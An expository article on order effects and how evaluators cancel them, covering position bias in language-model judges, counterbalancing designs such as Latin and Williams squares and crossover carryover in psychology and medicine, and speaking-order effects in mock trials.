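# Order-invariant evaluation: counterbalancing, position swapping and randomized speaking order

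## What order effects are and how evaluators try to cancel them

An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which items are presented. Order effects occur in psychology experiments and when one language model grades the output of another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 compared answers from two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 chose it as the more detailed and cited its advice on dress code and language. When the order was reversed, with the text unchanged, GPT-4 chose the Vicuna answer as the more detailed and cited its advice on titles and eye contact. Both explanations are accurate as far as they go, since each answer covers topics that the other leaves out.

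A primacy effect is an advantage for what comes first, and a recency effect is an advantage for what comes last. Position bias is a judge's preference for a slot (first or second, A or B) whatever fills it. The direction of the bias can differ from task to task even for one judge, so an evaluator can't measure a model's bias once and subtract it everywhere. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and its verdict depended on the order in 329 comparisons. It chose the second slot in both orders in 273 of these and the first slot in both orders in 27.

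A judge can give the same verdicts on repeated trials and still show an order effect. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small language models 100 pairs of answers twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. When they swapped the answers, between 19 and 47 verdicts changed, depending on the model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that repeatability can even hide an order effect, because a judge that always picks slot A would be perfectly repeatable. They ran 21 models on pairs in both orders and measured how far slot A's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which was among the most repeatable judges they tested.

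### Four responses

Counterbalancing arranges a study so that every condition appears equally often in each position. With two conditions, half the participants get A and then B, and the other half get B and then A. Any effect of going first therefore applies to A and B equally often. The teaching notes *Counterbalancing in the Design of Experiments* explain how the design also reveals order effects. If the difference between A and B is larger in one group than in the other, order mattered. Sports leagues do something similar when each pair of teams plays once at each team's ground.

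*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between answers to the same prompt in which presentation order was not balanced. Language-model judges compared every pair once, always with the earlier-listed answer in slot A. An answer's place in the list was almost uncorrelated with its quality (a correlation of 0.05). Yet when four answers competed, and chance would have given each position 25% of the wins, the judge Nemotron picked the first-listed answer as the overall winner 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek picked the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time.

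Randomizing the order takes less effort than counterbalancing. The evaluator draws the order by chance for each trial, so the orders balance only on average. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), each item took part in 40 comparisons with a random order. Items came first in about 20 of the 40, give or take three (a standard deviation of 0.079 in the share). That much imbalance is tolerable in a large study but risky in a small one. The same teaching notes recommend a random order for each participant when there are eight items to rate, and exact counterbalancing when there are only two.

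A third option is to have the same judge assess the same material in several orders and average the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, scored each answer once in each position and averaged the two scores. Without averaging, and with ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own answers on 2.5% of 80 questions when Vicuna came first and on 82.5% when it came second. They also tested whether the gain from averaging came merely from scoring more often. Six scorings in one order agreed with the human majority on 55.6% of questions, while three scorings in each order agreed on 58.7%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 60.9% and 62.5%. The gains are small and come from only 80 questions, but agreement rose with both judges. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of items: two items have two orders, three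 have six, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so evaluators use a sample of orders for longer lists.

Evaluators can also discard any verdict that changes when the order is swapped. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if it won in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie, which is one of several possible rules for split verdicts. This approach can discard many verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions after a swap.

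The usefulness of the discarded verdicts seems to depend on the judge. For the small models that Shaik and colleagues tested, the first verdict was right on 47–51% of the pairs that flipped, which is about chance, compared with 60–69% of the pairs that did not. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested stronger models, which had to tell a sound machine-learning study design from a copy with a planted flaw. Many picked the sound design in one order only. But in the order where Claude Opus 4.6 got it right, its explanation identified the actual flaw 92% of the time, so recording a tie would usually discard a correct diagnosis.

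### A balanced study and an order-invariant judge

Balancing a study does nothing to the judge. Take the judge who always picks slot A and give it 100 pairs, with each contestant in slot A half the time. Every contestant wins half its contests. The total carries no trace of the bias, and no information either. An order-invariant judge gives the same verdict in every order, so there is no bias to cancel and no need to average. (With only two options, a consistent judge is one who would pick the same option in both orders.)

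*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction as a formula for models that score a batch of documents in one prompt. A document's score is its mean over all orders plus a residual that depends on the particular order. Averaging estimates the mean, while an order-invariant scorer has no residual to average out. The difference matters when someone acts on a single score. The paper compares five trained scorers of almost equal ranking quality, within 0.010 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, using a cutoff to decide which documents to keep. When the documents were reshuffled, the sets a scorer kept before and after overlapped by 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the scorer.

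The most stable of the five was trained with a penalty for scoring the same document differently in different orders. A single pass through that model gave steadier selections than averaging over ten orders from a model without this training. The penalty reduces the order effect but does not eliminate it. Some architectures do eliminate it by restricting what the model can compare across documents, but this limits the comparison that putting them in one prompt was meant to allow.

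Larger models may be getting closer to invariance without help. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions from A through to D. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell by as much as 56.9 percentage points between positions, while the accuracy of models that write out long reasoning before they answer barely changed. But they measured accuracy over a whole set of questions, which can stay the same if individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right in equal numbers. Large models also still flip their choices on the advertisement pairs of Ai and colleagues, which, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no right answer.

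### Separating the candidate from the slot

Judging each pair of texts in both orders lets an evaluator measure position bias as well as cancel it. Gondara and colleagues asked their judges for one of five verdicts and converted each into a score for the text in slot A: +2 for much better than the text in slot B, +1 for slightly better, 0 for a tie, −1 for slightly worse and −2 for much worse. Let *q* be the judge's preference for one of the two texts, called the candidate, and *b* the judge's preference for slot A. When the candidate moves from slot A to slot B, the contribution of *q* to the score changes sign, while that of *b* stays the same.

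Candidate in slot A: *v*₁ = *q* + *b*

Candidate in slot B: *v*₂ = −*q* + *b*

Half the difference, *q* = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2, gives the preference for the candidate, and half the sum, *b* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2, gives the preference for the slot.

Suppose a judge rates slot A much better when it holds the candidate (+2) and slightly better after the swap (+1). Then the preference for the candidate is *q* = 0.5 and the bias toward slot A is *b* = 1.5. The verdict flipped because the bias is three times as large as the preference, but the scores still show that the judge mildly prefers the candidate. The winner changes whenever *b* exceeds *q* in absolute size, so flips are more common among close pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its verdict in 98.8% of cases when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and in 67.5% when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which is closer in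 quality.

Gondara and colleagues applied the formula to 500 candidates per judge, each compared with a fixed reference answer of slightly above-average quality. They estimated *q* = −0.52 and *b* = −0.33 for DeepSeek, and *q* = −0.07 and *b* = +0.89 for Nemotron. If they had run only the order with the candidate in slot A, the average scores would have been −0.85 and +0.82, and DeepSeek would have appeared to rate the candidates clearly below the reference and Nemotron clearly above it. With the slot effect removed, both judges lean towards the reference, though Nemotron does so only barely.

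When a judge only names a winner, the same sum works on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* traces this idea to Davidson and Beaver, who in 1977 added a home advantage to a standard model of contests. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fit such a model to language-model judges and note that the average of the two probabilities is not the probability an unbiased judge would give. With *q* = 1 and *b* = 2 on this scale, the candidate wins 95% of the time in slot A and 27% in slot B, an average of 61%. Without the slot bias it would win 73%. Averaging therefore identifies the right favourite but understates its lead.

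All of this assumes that *q* and *b* do not interact, meaning that slot A is worth the same whichever text fills it. This could easily be false, since a text with a strong opening may gain more from coming first than its rival does. If the slot is worth *b*₁ to the candidate and *b*₂ to the rival, half the difference is *q* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2, and the evaluator mistakes the extra term for a difference in quality. The evaluator can't detect this error from the two scores, because some values of *q* and *b* will fit any two scores. The formula also treats the step from "tie" to "slightly better" on the five-point scale as equal to the step from "slightly better" to "much better", and a judge who has already chosen "much better" can't go higher.

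Comparing identical texts checks for bias without a statistical model, since any verdict other than a tie must come from the slot. Nemotron called a tie in only 42.3% of these comparisons, and its average score of +0.92 is close to the formula's *b* of +0.89. DeepSeek called a tie in 95.8%, although the formula gives it a real bias on texts that differ. Either the bias is too small to break a tie, or it appears only when the texts differ.

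Testing with identical answers probably understates the position bias that matters in use. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used such a test on five models, found a bias of at most 0.04 and concluded that position bias is now negligible. Norman and colleagues measured 0.125 for one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on answers that differed, although they used a different scale.

### What a change of order can alter

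The formula also assumes that a new order changes only the slot each item occupies. That is nearly true of the etiquette answers. Both texts were complete before the judging began, and a language model that starts each comparison afresh carries nothing over from the previous one. The evaluator can therefore swap the texts and swap them back without altering either one.

When the judge is a person, changing the order also changes the judge's state of mind. Someone who has heard the prosecution has begun to form an opinion before the defence speaks, even if both speeches follow a fixed script. Nobody can unhear the first speech and then try the other order, so experimenters usually give different orders to different people. They also worry about carryover, the effect of an earlier condition that persists into a later one. Something similar may happen within a single prompt. In *Tampered ML*,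 several models that chose the sound design in both orders still reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length when that design came second.

In a live debate, the order can change what is said. The second speaker can answer the first, so if the two trade places, both will say different things. Swapping the finished speeches on the page does not undo this, because the rebuttal still responds to the other speech even when it is placed first. In the notation above, the candidate's side has one strength when it opens, *q*₁, and another when it replies, *q*₂. Half the difference between the scores gives the mean of *q*₁ and *q*₂, which is a fair summary of the side's strength over both orders. Half the sum gives *b* + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)/2, which combines the judge's preference for a slot with whatever a debater gains or loses by speaking first. The two scores alone can't separate these effects.

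## Counterbalancing in psychology experiments

Psychologists can compare conditions by giving each one to a separate group of people (a between-subjects design) or by giving all of them to every person (a within-subjects design). Within-subjects designs usually need fewer people, because researchers compare each person's scores across conditions, so differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, cites simulations in which a between-subjects design sometimes needed four to eight times as many participants to have an acceptable chance of detecting an effect.

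When each participant goes through every condition, a score may depend on how late a condition comes, because people can improve with practice or tire as the session goes on. The effects of one condition may also carry over to the next. Counterbalancing works well against practice and fatigue, but it works against carryover only under assumptions that are hard to check.

Experimental psychology has faced this problem since its beginning. Fechner's 1860 chapter *Specielles zur Methode richtiger und falscher Fälle, in Anwendung auf die Gewichtsversuche* applied the "method of right and wrong cases" to lifted weights. In this method, a person judges which of two weights is heavier, and the experimenter counts the right and wrong answers. If the person lifted the weights one after the other and the heavier one always came second, a habit of calling the second weight heavier would look like an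 accurate sense of weight.

### AB/BA and ABBA

The simplest counterbalanced experiment is the AB/BA design, in which half the participants, chosen at random, do A first and the rest do B first. When people can do each condition more than once, researchers can also balance the order within each person by using the sequence ABBA. If scores rise by one point per trial through practice alone, the sequence ABAB adds 0 and 2 points to A's scores and 1 and 3 to B's, giving B an average advantage of one point. ABBA adds 0 and 3 points to A's scores and 1 and 2 to B's, an average of 1.5 for each. The same method works for longer lists, with ABCD followed by DCBA. The textbook chapter *Control Problems in Experimental Research* calls it reverse counterbalancing and gives the example of J. Ridley Stroop's work in the 1930s, in which people named the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue.

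ABBA cancels only a steady drift, but practice often helps most at the start. If the practice gains on four trials are 0, 6, 9 and 10, A averages 5 and B averages 7.5, so B again gets an undeserved advantage. Giving half the participants BAAB instead solves this. Participants may also notice the pattern and anticipate the next condition, so some researchers randomize in blocks, where every condition comes up once, in random order, before any is repeated.

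Neither arrangement does much to control carryover. In ABBA, for example, B follows A once and itself once, while A follows only B.

### Latin squares

Using every possible order equally often is rarely practical with more than a few conditions, because six conditions can be ordered in 720 ways. *Control Problems in Experimental Research* describes a study by Reynolds (1992) that used a separate random order for each player when 15 chess players looked at six unfinished games and estimated how skilled the opponents were.

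A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are conditions. It is a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. If each row is the order for one participant and each column is a position in the session, every condition appears equally often in every position.

Agricultural researchers used the idea first. Richardson (2018), in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, traces it to the French agronomist Cretté de Palluel, who in 1788 compared four diets on sheep of four breeds. Every month for four months he slaughtered one sheep of each breed and one on each diet, so that neither breed nor season could distort the comparison. The modern use began with the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1925. Fisher wanted to compare five treatments on 25 plots of beet in a field where some parts were more fertile than others. Each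 treatment appeared once in every row and once in every column. Differences between rows and columns accounted for 70% of the variation in yield, and removing them from the analysis cut the unexplained variance from about 335 to 146.

Psychologists took up Latin squares in the 1940s. Garrett and Zubin (1943) described an experiment in which people identified four colours as the light grew brighter, with a different order of colours for each of four groups. The researchers had made the square by rotating a single sequence, which in letters looks like this:

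| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Group 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Group 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Group 4 | D | A | B | C |

Every colour appears once in each position, so a drift in performance from practice or fatigue can't favour any of them, whether it is steady or uneven. But B comes directly after A in three of the four groups, and never directly after C or D. If seeing A makes B harder to identify, B will score worse because of the order. Bugelski raised this objection in 1949, but researchers still rotate sequences. Richardson looked at five papers from 2016 that used Latin squares to balance the order of conditions. None explained how the square was chosen, and one lead author told Richardson that the team had rotated three conditions.

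### The Williams square

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, gave a method for building squares that also balance how often each condition comes directly before each of the others. For four conditions, the first row is A, B, D, C. Each later row moves every letter in the row above one step along the alphabet, with D going back to A.

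| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition still appears once in every position, and each of the twelve possible ways to put one condition directly before another now occurs once. For example, A comes directly before B in group 1, D in group 2 and C in group 4, and it comes last in group 3.

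The square still leaves a good deal unbalanced. Brooks points out in *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders* that no condition ever follows itself and that no single participant's order is balanced. The balance appears only across all four rows, so the number of participants has to be a multiple of four. The square also doesn't balance effects that last longer than one trial. A is two places before B in one group and two places before D in another, but never two places before C, and only eight of the 24 possible runs of three different conditions occur. Each ordered pair of adjacent conditions also occurs at only one point in the session. A comes directly before B only at the start, when people are fresh, so the square can't show whether A would affect B the same way later.

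For an odd number of conditions, Williams's method needs twice as many orders as conditions. With three conditions, it uses all six possible orders.

The square also conflicts with Fisher's principle that researchers should pick their square at random from all the possible ones, to avoid any systematic arrangement. Few squares have the property Williams wanted. Richardson reports that if a researcher starts with a suitable square for six conditions and shuffles the last five columns, only four of the 120 possible results still balance which condition precedes which. Researchers can still assign the conditions to letters at random.

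If each person goes through many trials, Brooks's own method gives a single sequence in which every condition follows every condition, including itself, equally often. For three conditions, one such sequence is AABCCBBACA. This balance is impossible for most sequence lengths, and a random order almost never achieves it for one person.

Balancing the order keeps it from biasing the averages, but order still adds variation to the scores. Pollatsek and Well (1995), in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research*, warn that cognitive psychologists counterbalance constantly but rarely account for it in their analysis, which loses statistical power. Richardson shows how much this can matter with invented data from six people who read three passages under three sets of instructions, with a Latin square matching passages to instructions. The effect of the instructions was not significant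 when the analysis ignored the square (p = 0.26), but it was clear when the differences between passages were removed from the same scores (p < 0.001).

### Equal and unequal carryover

An AB/BA design gives the right answer only if carryover is the same in both directions. Suppose people solve word puzzles while hearing noise from the next room, which is predictable in condition A and unpredictable in condition B. People who start with A solve 8 puzzles on average, and people who start with B solve 5, so the true difference is 3.

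If doing either task adds 2 to the score on the other, people who start with A score 7 on B, and people who start with B score 10 on A. The online statistics tutorial *Carryover Effects* gives these scores.

| Equal carryover | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| B first | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

The two groups disagree about how much better A is, but their average is exactly right.

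Suppose that the carryover depends on which task came first. *Control Problems in Experimental Research* suggests how this could happen with noise. People who do well with predictable noise gain confidence and then do better with unpredictable noise than they otherwise would. People who start with unpredictable noise get discouraged and don't try as hard with predictable noise afterwards. Say the confidence adds 2 to the score on B and the discouragement takes 2 off the score on A.

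| Unequal carryover | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| B first | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

The design is as balanced as before, but the answer is now 1 instead of 3. Testing more people wouldn't help, because the error is the same for everyone. If each carryover were 4 points instead of 2, the average would put B ahead by 1.

Both groups in this table show the same difference between A and B, and it is wrong. In the table for equal carryover, the difference varied between the groups, but the average was right. So finding the same difference in both groups doesn't show that order had no effect. The sum of each group's two scores is a better clue to unequal carryover. Everyone does both tasks, so the sums should match unless task order changed the total or one group happened to contain better puzzle solvers.

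In general, let *c*_A be what condition A adds to the score on the next task, and *c*_B what condition B adds. Then

average difference = true difference + (*c*_B − *c*_A)/2

*Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) derives the same result from a standard statistical model. The estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers. In the example, *c*_A is +2 and *c*_B is −2, so half the difference is 2, which gives 3 − 2 = 1.

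A Williams square reduces this error without removing it. Each condition follows every other condition once but never follows itself, so A's carryover affects B's results but not A's own. With four conditions, the comparison of A with B is off by (*c*_B − *c*_A)/4. In the rotated square, where A usually follows D and B usually follows A, it is off by 3(*c*_D − *c*_A)/4. The main advantage of Williams's design is that researchers can estimate the carryovers and adjust the results for them. The accuracy of this adjustment depends on its assumptions, for example that A leaves the same carryover whichever condition comes next.

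Equal carryover is plausible in some experiments. The tutorial *The Problem of Carryover Effects* gives the example of comparing how fast people read colour names with how fast they name colours. Both tasks give people some practice at saying colour names, and both may tire them, probably to about the same degree. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes a case where equal carryover is implausible, a comparison of a drug with a placebo. Some of the drug may still be active when patients switch to the placebo, which would make the placebo look effective, but taking the placebo first is unlikely to change how patients respond to the drug.

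Poulton and Freeman drew psychologists' attention to this problem in 1966, calling it asymmetrical transfer. According to Richardson, they warned that AB/BA designs were vulnerable to it and recommended that researchers always be ready to run extra analyses to look for it. Poulton later proposed that it happens because people learn a strategy in one condition and keep using it in the next, where it is unnecessary or unsuitable. Other researchers disputed the details but broadly agreed that carryover makes AB/BA results harder to interpret. Poulton and Edwards showed in 1979 that larger Latin squares can have the same problem.

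### When to use separate groups

In 1973, Poulton advised psychologists to avoid within-subjects designs, or at least to back them up with between-subjects results. Greenwald thought this too strict and, in *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976), described three situations in which researchers should be wary of using them.

Counterbalancing may not be enough when researchers want to know how people perform without practice. Greenwald imagines a study of a tracking task under three levels of noise. In a within-subjects design, each person is tested at all three levels, so two of their three scores come after some practice, whatever the order. Counterbalancing spreads the practice evenly over the noise levels, but noise may bother beginners more than experts, and then the average mixes the effects of noise at different levels of practice. If the researchers care about experts, they can train everyone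 until performance levels off before starting the experiment.

Counterbalancing also doesn't help when seeing several conditions reveals what the study is about. Workers who notice the lighting change may guess that the experimenter is studying lighting and respond to that guess. List describes an experiment by Gneezy (2005) in which people judged a car seller whose lie about the car's condition cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who saw only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both versions. The smaller lie presumably seemed milder next to the larger one. Averaging over the two orders doesn't recover how people judge a lie they see on its own.

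The last is carryover, which Greenwald illustrates with a study that gives people three drugs and a placebo at intervals of 20 minutes. Counterbalancing only partly solves this problem, because one drug may interfere with another but not the other way round. Sometimes no order will work. *The Problem of Carryover Effects* describes experiments on incidental learning, in which people do a simple task with a list of words and then get a memory test that is a surprise only the first time.

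Greenwald disagreed with Poulton about whether separate groups always give the truer answer. People who meet only one condition still respond to a context, which is that condition itself. In a reaction-time experiment with a constant delay before each signal, for example, people learn when to expect the signal. Greenwald argued that researchers should choose the design that resembles the situation they want to study. Newspaper readers usually see articles from more and less credible sources side by side, so a within-subjects design may be better for studying how credibility affects persuasion. Patients with a phobia don't usually receive several kinds of therapy in a row, so a comparison of therapies should use separate groups.

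On this reading, Gneezy's 36% and 18% could both be correct, because they are answers to different questions. But a study in which everyone sees two lies can't show how people judge a lie they encounter on its own, however carefully researchers balance the order.

### Testing for carryover

Since unequal carryover shows up in the sums of people's scores, it seems natural to test for it and choose the analysis accordingly. The statistician James Grizzle proposed this for AB/BA trials in 1965, and it became standard advice in medical statistics. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, describes the procedure:

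1. Add up each person's two scores and compare the sums between the two groups. Because this test is weak, researchers usually counted a result as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%.
2. If the sums don't differ significantly, assume that there is no unequal carryover, and estimate the effect from the differences within each person.
3. If they do differ significantly, throw away the second period. Compare the first scores of the people who started with A with the first scores of the people who started with B, as if the study had used separate groups from the start.

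In 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman found that the two-stage procedure as a whole is misleading, although each step looks reasonable. The first scores, for example, can't contain any carryover because nothing came before them. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference in 95% of studies, but after the two-stage procedure the proportion can be far lower. Kabaila and Giri quote Freeman's verdict that the preliminary test is "too potentially misleading to be of practical use", and say that statisticians now widely accept this verdict.

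The test for carryover and the comparison of first scores use some of the same data, so a chance difference between the groups can distort both. Suppose A and B are equally hard and there is no carryover, but by chance the better puzzle solvers end up in the group that starts with A. They score 10 on both tasks, and the other group scores 6 on both. Each person's scores add up to 20 in the first group and 12 in the second, which looks like carryover. The researchers therefore compare only the first scores, 10 for A and 6 for B, and wrongly conclude that A is much easier. The differences within each person, which they ignored, are zero in both groups and would have correctly shown that the tasks are equally hard.

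Senn compared the false positive rates of the three analyses by simulating 1,000 trials with 24 patients each, in which the treatments were identical and there was no carryover. At the 5% level, about 50 trials should have shown a significant difference by chance. The within-person analysis found one in 50 trials, the first-period analysis in 53, and the two-stage procedure in 91. The carryover test was falsely positive in 99 trials, about as many as expected at the 10% level, and the first-period comparison was also significant in 48 of those. Of the remaining 901 trials, 43 were significant, close to the expected 5%. Almost all of the extra errors therefore came from the 99 trials in which the procedure switched to the first-period comparison to guard against carryover.

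In Senn's simulation, the correlation between a person's first and second scores, ρ, was set to 0.7, and the correlation between the two tests was 0.92. Kabaila and Giri's model gives the same value, using the formula √((1 + ρ)/2) for the correlation between the tests. Even if a person's two scores were uncorrelated, the formula would give 0.71.

The procedure can also easily miss carryover that is large enough to matter, because its test for carryover compares different people and so has all the noise that the within-subjects design was meant to avoid. Senn's *The controversy over the AB/BA design* compares the procedure to medical screening, which no statistician would assume is helpful without asking how often the test is wrong and what happens to people afterwards.

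More than 30 years after Freeman's paper, Senn (2022) complained in *Viewpoint* that some researchers still used the procedure. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* followed a similar logic, although it tested for carryover by comparing the scores taken just before each treatment period. It found significant carryover on a calculation test and used only the first period for that test. It found none on two other tests and used both periods for those.

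### Washout and first-period data

Preventing carryover is better than looking for it afterwards. The usual method is a washout period, a gap between conditions long enough for the first condition's effect to fade. Senn considers an adequate washout the only defence. In drug trials, researchers can work out the length of the gap from how quickly the drug leaves the blood. List notes that behavioural experiments rarely have a comparable guide, and suggests running pilot studies with different gaps to find how long the gap must be for the effects to be the same in both orders.

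A long gap creates other problems because things may change in the meantime. List discusses a study by Rodemeier (2023) in which customers of a grocery delivery website could pay to offset carbon emissions. Their choices implied that they would pay about €16 per tonne. In a survey of the same customers 10 to 11 months later, the average answer was €200. Carryover from the website seems unlikely after so long. But the survey always came second, so the comparison can't separate the effect of asking a hypothetical question from any change in attitudes to the climate in between. Some participants may also have dropped out.

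Researchers can sometimes avoid carryover by making sure participants don't notice the conditions. In another of List's examples, from 2004, men and women working for the experimenter approached the same sports-card dealers a few hours apart and bargained over the same kinds of goods. The dealers didn't know they were in an experiment, and they dealt with so many customers that one more was unlikely to affect how they treated the next. The order of the buyers had no visible effect on the dealers' offers.

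None of this helps when an effect is permanent. Greenwald points out that separating conditions in time works only if their effects wear off, and someone who has learned a strategy or found out about a surprise test won't forget it during a break. A language-model judge, by contrast, can start afresh. With permanent effects, researchers have to use only the data from each person's first condition. This is legitimate if they decide on it in advance, but Freeman's result rules out basing the decision on a test of the same data.

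Using only the first period multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2/(1 − ρ) in Kabaila and Giri's model. With Senn's correlation of ρ = 0.7, researchers would need almost seven times as many people to get the same precision. If they expect to discard the second period, they may as well skip it and spend the money on more participants. Kabaila and Giri say the AB/BA design isn't appropriate at all without strong prior reasons to think the two carryovers are equal.

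Others are more tolerant of carryover, at least when testing whether there is any effect. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* cites a result by Willan and Pater that the within-person analysis is more likely to detect a real effect than the first-period analysis as long as the carryover, as a share of the treatment effect, is below 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.7 this limit is about 1.2, so the within-person analysis would be more sensitive even if a drug's entire effect lasted into the placebo period. But in that case it would underestimate the effect by half, so researchers who need to know how well the drug works would still have to use a washout or separate groups.

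## Mock trials with the order of the two sides reversed

In the 1950s psychologists disagreed about whether it was better to speak first or last. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes a 1957 book on the question by Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale. Many studies of persuasion had found an advantage for the first side, others for the last, and some for neither.

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could decide which side gained from the speaking order. They used the transcript of a court case in which someone sought damages over a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited it into two blocks, one with all the material supporting the plaintiff and one with all the defendant's. People heard recordings of both blocks, each about 45 minutes long, with some hearing the plaintiff's side first and others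 the defendant's. They heard the second side either immediately after the first or a week later, and gave their judgment either straight after the second side or a week after it.

| Gap between the two sides | Gap before the judgment | Which side gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The first |
| One week | None | The last |
| One week | One week | Neither |

Forgetting explains part of this pattern, because people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a speech has an influence of 10 as it ends, 9 once the other side has spoken, 4 after a week and 3 after two weeks, and that going first always adds 1. In the four schedules, the first and last sides would have influences of 10 and 10, 5 and 4, 5 and 10, and 4 and 4. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in the table only if they include the extra 1 for going first, which forgetting doesn't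 explain. Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and differences in memory did not account for the change in opinion. They suspected that people were more willing to accept what the first side told them.

The size and direction of an order effect depend on the procedure as well as the judge. The recordings were the same in either order, as a finished transcript of a debate between AI systems would be, and only the delays differed between schedules. A correction measured under one schedule could therefore make verdicts worse under another, but a researcher who counterbalances doesn't need to know which side the schedule favours.

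### Interim verdicts

Other parts of the procedure matter besides delays. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and different people read the two parts in different orders. For three of the cases, participants rated the suspect's guilt after the first part as well as at the end.

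All four groups gave more weight to whatever came last. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final rating of guilt was higher when the incriminating part came second, by 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for lay people. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that legal training reduces this effect. It included so few prosecutors and attorneys, though, that it could have missed a real difference. Asking for a rating after the first part moved the final rating further toward the second part.

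The participants read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they had followed the printed order. However, a supervised pilot with psychology students found the same recency effect. Three weeks later, the students judged the cases again with new names and sometimes in the other order, but many recognised the cases.

An interim verdict can also favor the side that spoke first. In a 2001 experiment by Carlson and Russo, mock jurors who had a tentative verdict interpreted later evidence as more consistent with it. But in a 1992 review of many studies of order effects, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn concluded that people who judge step by step usually show recency, and proposed a model to explain why.

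### The belief-adjustment model

In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, a person starts from the current belief, called the anchor, and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. The belief *C* runs from 0 (certainly innocent) to 1 (certainly guilty). In the notation that Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) use in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, the adjustment is

new *C* = old *C* + *w* × (*s* − *R*)

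Here *s* is the strength of the evidence, from −1 to +1, and *R* is the reference point that separates support from opposition. For a question such as whether a suspect is guilty, *R* is 0. The weight *w* depends on how much room the belief has to move:

- For supporting evidence, *w* = 1 − old *C*, the distance to certain guilt.
- For opposing evidence, *w* = old *C*, the distance to certain innocence.

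Hogarth and Einhorn also multiply each weight by a sensitivity between 0 and 1, because some people respond less to evidence than others. At the full sensitivity of 1, a juror's belief of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1 but fall by as much as 0.9.

Suppose that a fully sensitive juror starts at 0.5 and hears supporting evidence of strength 0.6 and opposing evidence of strength 0.3.

| | After the first piece | After the second piece |
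|---|---|---|
| Support first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.56 |
| Opposition first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.74 |

The average of the two final beliefs is 0.65. Each side does better by going last, because the other side has just moved the belief away from its position, leaving more room to move it back. The difference between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two sides' strengths, here 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, whatever the juror believed at the start.

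If both pieces support guilt, each one reduces the juror's remaining distance to 1 by a share equal to its strength. A juror who starts at 0.5 and hears pieces of strength 0.6 and 0.3 ends 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14 below 1, at 0.86, in either order.

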